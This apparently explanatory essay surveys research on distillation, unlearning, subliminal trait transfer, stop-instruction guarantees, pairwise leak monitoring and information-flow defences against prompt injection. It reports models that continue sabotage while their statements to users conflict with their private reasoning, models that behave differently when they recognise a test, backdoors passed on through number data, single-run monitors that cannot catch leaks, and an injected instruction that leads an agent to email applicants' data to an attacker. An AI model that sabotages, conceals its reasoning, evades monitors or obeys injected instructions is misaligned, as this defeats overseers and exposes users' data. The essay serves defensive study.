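The same doubt affects tests for sabotage. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four leading models they tested. In another set of sabotage tests, UK AISI warned that the results are less reliable because models may recognise an evaluation and change their behaviour. Some of these tests began with a history in which the model had already reasoned about sabotage. In 65% of the cases where Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its actions or statements to the user conflicted with its private reasoning, compared with 5% to 8% for two older Claude models. AISI doesn't know why. In such cases, a tester who compared only the visible work with a teacher's could miss sabotage that the reasoning would have revealed.

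## Identical outputs and different responses to further training

Comparing a student with its teacher after every possible history would expose any deceptive policy, but it couldn't distinguish two networks that compute the same policy with different weights. The difference in weights matters once someone trains the networks further. The firm might do this when it adds a product line, and anyone who downloads an open model can do it for any purpose.

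A network with two weights is enough to show the effect. It multiplies its input x by a and then by b. One copy has a = 0 and b = 10, the other has a = 0 and b = 1, and both output zero for every input. If we train each copy to output 1 when x = 1, we can use gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error fastest. With a squared error of ½(ab − 1)² and a step size of 0.01, the first copy reaches the target in one step. The second copy outputs only 0.01 after that step and needs about 150 steps to reach 0.9.

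A tester who sends a stop instruction changes what the agent observes, and the agent's policy already determines how it responds. Retraining changes the network itself, so even a complete list of the policy's responses isn't enough to tell whether the agent would still refuse to help a burglar after an hour of extra training.

### Matching an oracle, then retraining

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) ran this experiment on real networks in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, a paper on unlearning, the attempt to remove a capability from a network that already has it. They began with a *reference* model that had the unwanted capability and an *oracle* of the same design that had never learned it. In the language task, both models had 100 million parameters. They trained the reference model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and the oracle on only the English. In the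 arithmetic task, both models had 300 million parameters. The reference model learned all four operations, and the oracle learned only addition and subtraction.

Lee and colleagues then trained two students to copy the oracle, one starting from the reference model's weights and the other from random weights. The training text included the Korean or the multiplication and division problems, so the students also had to copy the oracle's poor performance on them. The forward KL divergence fell towards zero for both. Finally, they retrained the oracle and both students on the unwanted material for 500 steps.

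| Model | Starting weights | How fast it learned the unwanted material |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Random | Slowly |
| First student | Reference model's | Quickly |
| Second student | Random | About as slowly as the oracle |

For the language task, 500 steps amounted to about 8 million tokens of Korean, less than 1% of what the reference model was originally trained on. Lee and colleagues tried ten learning rates on every model and compared the models by the attacker's best result at each point. The first student relearned faster at every rate, so the finding doesn't depend on one particular learning rate.

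Because the divergence was only near zero, the first student's outputs might still have contained faint traces of Korean. But the second student was also only an approximate copy, and it relearned Korean slowly. The obvious explanation is that the first student learned from copying not to output Korean but kept most of the machinery for it, much as the weight b = 10 stays in place when a = 0.

### The price of a fresh start

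Developers have no oracle for a capability they failed to filter out of the training data, so Lee and colleagues used ordinary unlearning to make a substitute. One method trains a model to be as uncertain as possible on the unwanted material. It cut accuracy on multiplication and division, the unwanted skills, from 87% to 1%, while accuracy on addition and subtraction fell from 87.5% to 79.5%. Retraining quickly undid this suppression, but a randomly initialised student that copied the suppressed model resisted retraining much better, in some cases nearly as well as an oracle. In arithmetic, the gain was smaller with another method, which had done more damage to the wanted skills and left accuracy on the unwanted problems at about 7%, and a teacher that still shows some of a capability can pass it on to the student.

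Training a student from random weights costs about as much as training the original model. To make this cheaper, Lee and colleagues proposed UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), which damages the suppressed model instead of discarding it:

new weights = (1 − α) × suppressed weights + αβ × random noise.

The damaged copy then learns from the undamaged one until its wanted skills return. A larger α removes more of the hidden capability but lengthens the repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the compute and labels for only 0.01% of the data.

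These results come from small models, and the method did less well on a larger one. Lee and colleagues applied it to Gemma-2-2B, an open model with about 2 billion parameters, to remove knowledge useful for biological and cyber weapons. Their budget limited the repair to 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the model's original training data. With α = 0.25, the model's score on a general knowledge test dropped from 55% to 49%. With α = 0.6, the value used in the smaller tasks, it dropped to 25%, the level of random guessing. UNDO made the model harder to retrain, but its trade-off between lost knowledge and robustness was no better than that of rival methods. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the short repair, which is plausible because α = 0.6 had required 20% to 35% of the original data in the smaller tasks. Confirming it would require a longer repair.

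In the essay *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*, Lee argues that robust unlearning with little compute may be impossible, because a network doesn't store a capability in a separate place that someone could cut out. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) gives some reason to doubt the strongest form of this claim. It added a technique that targets minor components of a network's internal representations to existing unlearning methods. Models treated this way recovered less of the removed knowledge under retraining on all three datasets, without training a new network from scratch. These results don't show that the models relearn as slowly as an oracle that never had the knowledge.

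Test results also depend on which attack the tester tries. *DUET* (Zhong, Yang and Zhu, 2026) trains a model to behave as it would if a prompt told it to act as though it had never heard of, say, the Harry Potter books. The trained model then resists prompts designed to bring the knowledge back. However, its training starts from the original weights, as it did for the student that quickly relearned Korean, so its resistance to prompts is weak evidence that it would resist retraining. One earlier defence held up against several of the retraining attacks that Lee and colleagues tried, but was much weaker if the attacker first shrank the weights and added a little noise.

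### Preferences carried by random numbers

In the oracle experiment, the hidden capability was in the student's own starting weights. A teacher can also pass a hidden trait to a student through text with no visible connection to the trait. Alex Cloud and others named this *subliminal learning* in 2025. In the standard experiment, researchers instruct a language model "You love cats" and have it continue sequences of random numbers. They discard any answer that contains something other than numbers, then use the rest to train a student that starts as the same model without the instruction. After training, the student often names the cat when asked for its favourite animal.

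The effect can be strong or absent, depending on how the student is trained. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attributed it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a training method that keeps the original weights fixed and learns a correction to add to them. The correction's rank is the number of independent directions in which it can change each layer. They found the strongest transfer at intermediate ranks and none when training could change all the weights without this restriction.

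*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) showed that this conclusion was wrong. Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate for every rank, but low ranks need a higher one. When the rate was tuned separately for each rank, transfer was strongest at the lowest rank. After training on 25,800 number sequences, a student with a rank-1 correction named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights could all change. With 500,000 sequences, both kinds of student acquired the preference strongly. Repeating 10,000 sequences 40 times had much less effect on high-rank students than adding new sequences.

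Feng and colleagues suggest that constraints on training favour simple changes, and that acquiring a general liking for cats is a simpler way to fit the data than memorising thousands of sequences. Penalties that keep the student's weights near their starting values also increased transfer, even though developers use such penalties to limit unexpected changes.

Preferences for animals are harmless, but the experiments in *Beyond Owls* (2026) also transferred a backdoor, a tendency to hack in an agent task, and the ability to predict the outputs of a random network. The results were sensitive to the exact set-up, so they show that such transfer is possible but not that it is common.

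### Why the starting weights matter

Another network with two weights, u and v, shows how matching one output can change another. Its number output is u + v, and its liking for cats is u. The teacher starts at (0, 0), and training on cats moves it to (1, 0), which also raises its number output to 1. A student at (0, 0) is then trained to produce the same number output. Gradient descent changes both weights equally, so the student stops at (½, ½). It now matches the teacher's number output and has half the teacher's liking for cats, although it was trained only on numbers. A student that starts at (0, 2) has to lower its number output from 2 to 1, so it ends at (−½, 1½) and its liking for cats falls to −½.

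Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, analyse the general case. Suppose teacher and student start from the same weights, and let g be the gradient there of the loss the teacher is trained to reduce, meaning the direction in which that loss rises fastest. Let J be the matrix that converts a small change in the weights into a change in the outputs the student will copy. In simplified form, the argument has three steps:

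1. The teacher takes one small step, −η′g, which changes the copied outputs by −η′Jg.
2. The student takes one step to reduce the squared difference in those outputs. Its weights change by −ηη′JᵀJg.
3. The effect on the teacher's original loss, measured in the student, is approximately −ηη′‖Jg‖².

A squared length can't be negative, so the student's step reduces the teacher's loss or leaves it unchanged, whatever the copied outputs are about. If the student and teacher start from different points, the difference in their outputs mostly reflects that, and the student's step could raise or lower the teacher's loss.

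The guarantee covers only one small step by each network. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested a whole training run. Their teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits with ten of its outputs and had three more untrained outputs. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and learned only to match those three outputs on images of random noise. It then recognised 55% of real digits on average over 100 runs, where guessing would give 10%.

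The direction that improved the match was almost perpendicular to the one that improved digit recognition, with an average cosine of 0.0075, but the small overlap was positive in 78% of steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed the overlap from each step, digit-recognition accuracy fell to 10%, while the match to the three outputs improved just as fast. The two students were therefore equally close to the teacher on the outputs they had copied, but their accuracy differed by 45 percentage points in digit recognition, which training did not measure.

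In language models, the trait seems to transfer as a direction in the network's internal activity. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the instruction to love cats has much the same effect as adding a fixed vector to that activity. A student trained on the teacher's numbers develops a similar vector. When they kept the instruction but removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote, students acquired almost none of the preference. Preferences also didn't transfer for animals whose vector couldn't change the original model's stated favourite, such as raccoons and frogs.

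This also explains why it matters that the teacher and student start from the same model. The vector affects the choice of numbers through quirks of one particular model, so the vector for cats affects numbers differently in another model. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that shuffling the numbers within each answer destroys the signal, which fits this dependence on quirks. Feng and colleagues found only weak transfer between different models. Such transfer is easier when the teacher answers ordinary questions instead of writing numbers, apparently because faint hints of the preference survive filtering. Starting the student from a different model doesn't protect against these hints, because any model could learn from them.

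### What copying leaves behind and what it passes on

Copying can therefore remove a hidden capability or transmit a hidden trait, and the distance between the outputs that developers compare doesn't reveal which has happened. Lee and colleagues' students nearly matched the oracle even on Korean text, and only retraining distinguished them. A student that has acquired a liking for cats, however, already has a different policy, which someone can discover by asking about animals in the right context. Nief and colleagues trained one student on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher, with a system prompt that introduced the student as ChatGPT. The student mentioned wolves in 98% of its answers about animals under that prompt and in 1% under the prompt that introduced it as Qwen, its real name.

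The firm's student is smaller than its teacher, so it can't have the same starting weights unless developers build it by removing parts of the teacher. That makes transmission through meaningless data less likely. The student's earlier training is a greater concern. If it starts as a small model trained on internet text, it keeps what it learned from that text, and copying a safe teacher may only suppress the unwanted parts. The firm could start from random weights instead, but would then have to pay for all of the student's training.

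Lee speculates that training a student from random weights might also help when the teacher is deceptive, because the student would learn the behaviour the teacher displays, not what it hides. This is reasonable, since the student inherits none of the weights that produce the hidden behaviour. But if the teacher misbehaves in even a few of the recordings, the student will learn that too. The student may also fail in situations the recordings don't cover.

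Definitions of corrigibility that mention intention, such as the 2015 criterion on manipulation, have the same problem. Suppose one network has a suppressed tendency to manipulate people and another never had one, and both now have the same policy. A behavioural definition classifies them the same way. A definition based on attempts to manipulate might distinguish them, but their outputs provide no evidence of a difference. Retraining provides some evidence, because the network with the suppressed tendency might learn to manipulate people faster, but a network could also learn this quickly just because it is good at predicting people.

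## Ways to carry these properties from teacher to student

The firm's records contain no stop instructions because nobody sends any. The firm could send one at a random moment in some training runs, chosen at random. "A stop instruction arrives and the agent carries on" then has a positive probability under any agent that would ignore the instruction, and a close copy of an obedient teacher will rarely cause this event.

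### Stop instructions at random

The guarantee is stronger when the coin gives more runs an instruction. At a total variation distance ε of 0.001, raising the share p of runs with an instruction from one in 1,000 to one in ten lowers the limit ε/p on disobedience from 100% to 1%.

Under the same assumptions as before, the firm can also keep disobedience below 1% with about 150,000 recordings instead of 15 million.

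Only the coin flip determines whether an instruction arrives, so neither the staff's habits nor the agent's behaviour can distort the results. Random instructions would expose even the agent that cleared its error log, because they would also arrive in runs where staff saw nothing wrong.

The firm can treat the confidential record the same way, by giving the agent invented records that list the employee as leaving half the time. Both kinds of record are then common, so a student that closely copies the teacher can't always write "3" when the employee is leaving. The drawbacks are interrupted work and made-up data. The teacher has to go through the same interruptions, and the student will copy whatever the teacher does when told to stop.

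The 1% limit is an average over all the moments when instructions arrive. If there are 100 equally likely moments, each accounts for one run in 1,000, and the limit for any single moment is again 100%. The firm can send more instructions at the moments that matter most, but only if it knows which those are.

Interventions that nobody thought of still have probability zero. Training with typed stop instructions does not guarantee how the student will respond to a revoked password or a transcribed phone call. Also, because random instructions are by design unrelated to what the agent has just done, they will seldom follow alarming behaviour, which is when staff are most likely to want the agent to stop.

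### Closeness on every history

A stronger requirement is that the student match the teacher after every history, however rare. Let δ be the largest distance between their action probabilities at any history:

δ = max over h of TV(π(· | h), σ(· | h)).

While the two agents share the same history of choices and observations, their next choices can be paired so that they differ with probability at most δ. So in any environment, as with labelled Markov chains, the distance between the agents' distributions over t steps is at most 1 − (1 − δ)ᵗ, which is at most tδ.

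If the student departs from the teacher by at most δ at every history, that limit holds even when the student's policy is deceptive or somebody sends a stop instruction at the worst possible moment. If the teacher always stops at once, the student does so with probability at least 1 − δ. If the teacher's messages don't depend on the record, the student's message distributions under two different records are at most 2tδ apart over t steps. Keeping this difference below 0.001 over 1,000 steps requires a δ below one in two million. The guarantee wouldn't cover how the student responds to retraining, though starting the student from random weights offers some protection there.

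No developer can check every history, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ different ten-token texts. The developer therefore has to infer what the student would do after unchecked histories from what it does after checked ones, which requires an assumption about the policies the network can represent.

Suppose the teacher's and student's log-odds of asking before deleting are each a weighted sum of the same few known features of the history. The difference between their log-odds is then also a weighted sum of those features. For example, let the features be a constant 1 and the number of files in the folder, and suppose the log-odds differ by at most 0.01 for folders of 10 and 20 files. Since (1, 40) = 3 × (1, 20) − 2 × (1, 10), they differ by at most 3 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.05 for a folder of 40 files.

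We can now add a feature that is 1 when the monitoring page is open and 0 when it is closed. If the page was open in every recording, any combination of recorded histories that gives the constant its correct value of 1 also gives the new feature the value 1. No combination therefore matches a history with the page closed, so the error there could be anything. Even for this very simple class of policies, everything the student's behaviour might depend on must vary across the recordings.

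A large language model learns its own features, so nobody has a list of what to vary. A limit on how fast outputs could change was enough for the chemical reactor described earlier, because nearby states call for similar actions, but adding "don't" to an instruction can reverse what the office agent should do. Developers can search for histories where the student and teacher differ most, and train on those. But the largest difference they find is only a lower bound on δ, and in the sleeper agent experiments this kind of training sometimes taught models to recognise their trigger more precisely.

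The imitator that queries its teacher when its leading candidates disagree doesn't need to be close to the teacher everywhere, because the teacher makes the uncertain decisions. This approach still assumes that the teacher's policy is one of the candidates.

### Running the agent twice

Secrecy and consistent behaviour under observation are requirements on pairs of runs, so the firm can test pairs. Clarkson and Schneider prove that this approach works for every k-safety requirement. They combine k copies of a system S into a single system Sᵏ, whose state at each moment lists the states of all k copies. For every k-safety hyperproperty K, there is an ordinary safety property K′ such that

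S satisfies K exactly when Sᵏ satisfies K′.

Any k runs of S that together prove a violation form a single run of Sᵏ, in which the violation happens at an identifiable moment. An engineer can therefore prove that Sᵏ satisfies K′ with an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. For observational determinism, the invariant might be that two copies with the same public inputs have sent the same messages so far.

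Comparing runs in pairs also makes a leak an event, so the guarantee for close copies applies to it. Suppose the firm runs the agent twice on the same scripted requests, once with a record that lists the employee as staying and once with a record that lists the employee as leaving. If the teacher's messages depend only on the requests, they are the same in both runs. If the student is within ε of the teacher under each record, independent pairs of student runs are within 2ε of the teacher's pairs, so the student's messages differ between the two runs with probability at most 2ε.

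For a finite model of a system, how hard a requirement is to check depends on its form. Finkbeiner explains that checking a requirement on all pairs of runs, such as observational determinism, takes memory that grows only with the logarithm of the model's size. Generalized noninterference is harder to check because it requires a suitable third run to exist for every pair. Each switch between "for all" and "there exists" exponentially increases the resources needed. A language model has far too many states for either kind of check, so developers have to sample pairs.

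Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, measured how much a second run helps a judge who is looking for leaks. Let P₀ be the distribution of single runs from a system that keeps its secrets, and P₁ the distribution from one that leaks. A judge's balanced accuracy is the average of the share of clean runs it approves and the share of leaking runs it blocks. Whatever set of runs the judge approves, its probability differs by at most TV(P₀, P₁) between the two systems, so a judge who sees one run has a balanced accuracy of at most

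½ + ½ TV(P₀, P₁).

In Xu's main experiment, an assistant told a customer a personal detail that was either the customer's own or someone else's. Xu drew both details at random from the same list, so a single run gave no clue about whose detail it was, and expected accuracy was limited to 50%. Language models told to imagine a second run and compare it with the first scored 50.4%. When Xu gave them an actual second run, in which the other customer's data had been changed, and a rule for comparing the two, they scored 90.0%.

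If an agent chooses its words at random, two runs can differ even when the secret has no influence. Xu shows that a tester needs about 1/ε² runs under each condition to distinguish a system with no dependence from one whose output distributions are ε apart, even if the output is a single yes or no. A frequency measured over k runs fluctuates by about 1/√k, so a difference of 0.01 takes on the order of 10,000 runs to detect, and one of 0.001 takes about a million.

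This applies to testers who see only the outputs. Developers who can read the network's next-token probabilities can calculate exactly how likely a given message is under each record. The log ratio of these two probabilities, averaged over the student's messages, estimates the KL divergence between its outputs under the two records, and developers can add this divergence to the training loss. They don't need a teacher for this, so the student could end up keeping secrets better than its teacher. But the penalty covers only the pairs of records that developers construct, and the student may behave differently on real records if it can distinguish them from those pairs.

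### Checking one action at a time

Many firms control agents by approving or refusing each action separately. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) shows why this can't replace comparing an agent's actions across different cases. In its example, an assistant may tell colleagues when its user is free, but its offers must not depend on why the user is busy. The assistant offers slot 10 if the user's other appointment is an ordinary meeting, and slot 11 if it is a confidential interview. Both slots are free in both cases, so neither offer looks wrong on its own.

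Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that examines runs one at a time and never raises a false alarm can't detect any violation of this kind. Any run could come from a compliant assistant that acts the same way whatever the reason for the appointment, so objecting to it would be a false alarm. They also asked nine language models to judge the assistant's actions one by one. Eight models approved every action in all 30 trials, and Kimi-K2.6 objected in three. When the models saw both runs together, Llama-4-Maverick objected in 17 of 30 trials and the other eight objected in every trial.

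The theorem covers only monitors with no false alarms. Xu's limit shows how much a monitor might gain from allowing some false alarms. The gain might be large if leaking runs usually look unusual, but there is none if they look like any other run. The theorem also doesn't imply that real assistants leak in this way. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no dependence on the hidden reason in 80 trials, so its rate of such leaks is below 3.7% with 95% confidence.

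Pandey and colleagues conclude that to detect these violations, a firm must accept false alarms, audit samples of runs afterwards, or compare runs during operation. It can also prevent them by having the assistant write its offers from a calendar that shows only which slots are free.

### Labels outside the network

An office agent that has never read the confidential record can't reveal it, but it also can't do work that requires the record, such as preparing a departing employee's final payslip. *Information-flow control* labels data and restricts where labelled data may go, so the agent can use the record for some purposes and not others. Ordinary software outside the network stores the labels and enforces the restrictions, so enforcement doesn't depend on what the student has learned.

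Developers have applied this to agents mainly to stop *prompt injection*, in which instructions hidden in an email or web page hijack the agent. One of the best-known systems is CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request, but no untrusted data, and writes a plan as a short program.
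2. A quarantined model, which can't use tools, reads emails and documents and extracts the values the plan needs, such as a date.
3. An interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its sources and permitted readers.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the firm's policies and allows or refuses the call.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) introduces FIDES, a Microsoft system whose planning model chooses its next step as results come in. Each piece of data has a label that lists its permitted readers and records whether its source is trusted. Data made from two pieces gets the stricter combination of their labels. For example, if Ann, Bob and Carol may read one file, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both.

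FIDES gives whatever the planning model writes the combined label of everything in the model's conversation. When a tool returns data that would make this label stricter, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can still pass the data to another tool by name, and FIDES then checks the data's own label.

Suppose only the personnel department may read the confidential record. Once the office agent has read it, FIDES would block anything the agent writes in that conversation from going to a customer. If the record instead stays in a variable that the agent doesn't read, the agent can still write to customers, and the record can't affect whether it writes "three" or "3".

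### What the labels cost

AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection, contains 97 tasks in four simulated workplaces. Costa and colleagues found that 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent using GPT-4o. With policies enforced, none succeeded against either the basic agent or FIDES. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed without attacks.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
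|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic, with policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Storing data in variables recovered much of the lost usefulness in three of the workplaces, but the model often used the variables incorrectly. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

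CaMeL also stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025). It reduces task success, but this reduction seems to shrink as models improve. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested it with five models on professional tasks shared among several agents. CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. These tests used CaMeL's separation of planning from untrusted data, without any policies on where data could go. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halves the number of banking tasks it completes.

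Much of the lost usefulness comes from refusing harmless actions. *SPA* (2026) reports that labels reduced successful attacks from four to none in 949 attempts, but also cut completed tasks from 53.0% to 29.0%. The checks rejected about 53% of runs, typically because the plan used outside data in a protected tool. That is a large loss for stopping four attacks, although the guarantee also covers attacks not included in the test.

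Other systems from 2026 are designed to reduce this loss in task completion. *APPA* (2026) gives an agent ways to recover after a refusal instead of abandoning the task. The agent completed 64.2% to 91% of tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) lets a quarantined model use tools, but restricts those tools once the model has read untrusted data. With policies on, its agent completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL.

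In a harsher test of the same agent, the researchers made the quarantined models follow the attacker's instructions directly. With policies on, the agent resisted all 735 attacks with each of four models, but completed only 294 to 351 of the 735 tasks. Without policies, it resisted 425 to 621 attacks and completed 494 to 558 tasks.

In a long task, more and more data becomes restricted, because combining data can make its label stricter but never looser. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated this "label creep" in teams of agents. The spread slowed when they used more agents, linked them directly, or concentrated sensitive tools in a few agents. But no arrangement prevented it completely, and the number of links to monitor can grow with the square of the number of agents. They conclude that firms also need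 *declassification*, which means deliberately loosening labels.

Declassification can allow the leak that the labels were meant to prevent. For example, FIDES lets policies accept a yes-or-no answer derived from restricted data, because a single bit can hardly carry an attacker's instructions. However, the office agent needs only one bit to choose between "three" and "3".

### Influences that labels miss

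Labels that follow data don't always show how the data affects decisions. Costa and colleagues prove that FIDES can enforce *explicit secrecy*, which prevents secret data from flowing directly into public outputs. This is weaker than noninterference, because someone who sees which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may still learn about the secret. Their model also ignores timing, so it wouldn't catch a student that answers more slowly when the employee is leaving. They consider full noninterference too restrictive because it would essentially forbid any publicly visible action after the agent has read a secret.

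CaMeL tracks some decisions, but Garby and colleagues found a gap. Suppose the office agent runs a program that starts with two public flags, A and B, both true. If the record lists the employee as leaving, the program sets A to false. If A is still true, it sets B to false. If B is still true, it sends an email, so the email goes out exactly when the employee is leaving. In that case, CaMeL labels A as secret because the record determined its value. But the program skips the step that would have changed B, so CaMeL leaves B public and allows the email.

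Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language, LLMbda, to close such gaps. They proved, with a proof checked in the proof assistant Lean, that every program in it, including agents that write and run their own code, satisfies a form of probabilistic noninterference. The theorem treats a model's replies as random draws that depend only on the conversation, so it applies whatever a student has learned. However, a secret can still affect whether a program finishes. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, an agent written in LLMbda resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks and did about as well as CaMeL does without its policy checks.

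Protecting each agent separately may also fail to protect a team. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each running CaMeL, and hid an instruction in a database of job applicants. A coordinating agent included a summary of the database in its request to a notification agent, which treated the whole request as trusted and emailed the applicants' data to the attacker. To prevent this, the researchers sent instructions and data through separate channels and kept the labels attached. Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately, and never with the separate channels.

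Outside checks can also restore liveness properties that a student may have lost. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension of CaMeL converts a plan into a finite-state model before any tool runs, so it can check requirements such as "if the agent opens an incident ticket, it eventually closes it". If some path through the plan breaks the requirement, the privileged model receives that path as feedback and tries to repair the plan. The check sometimes rejects safe plans because it allows for loops running any number of times.

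An interpreter that controls every tool call could also enforce stop instructions by refusing all further calls once one arrives. Like cutting the power, this wouldn't depend on what the student decides. But it would work only for actions that pass through the interpreter, and it wouldn't change what the student is disposed to do. A student that could still send messages might persuade staff not to stop it. If the firm later ran the same student without the interpreter, the student might carry on when told to stop.
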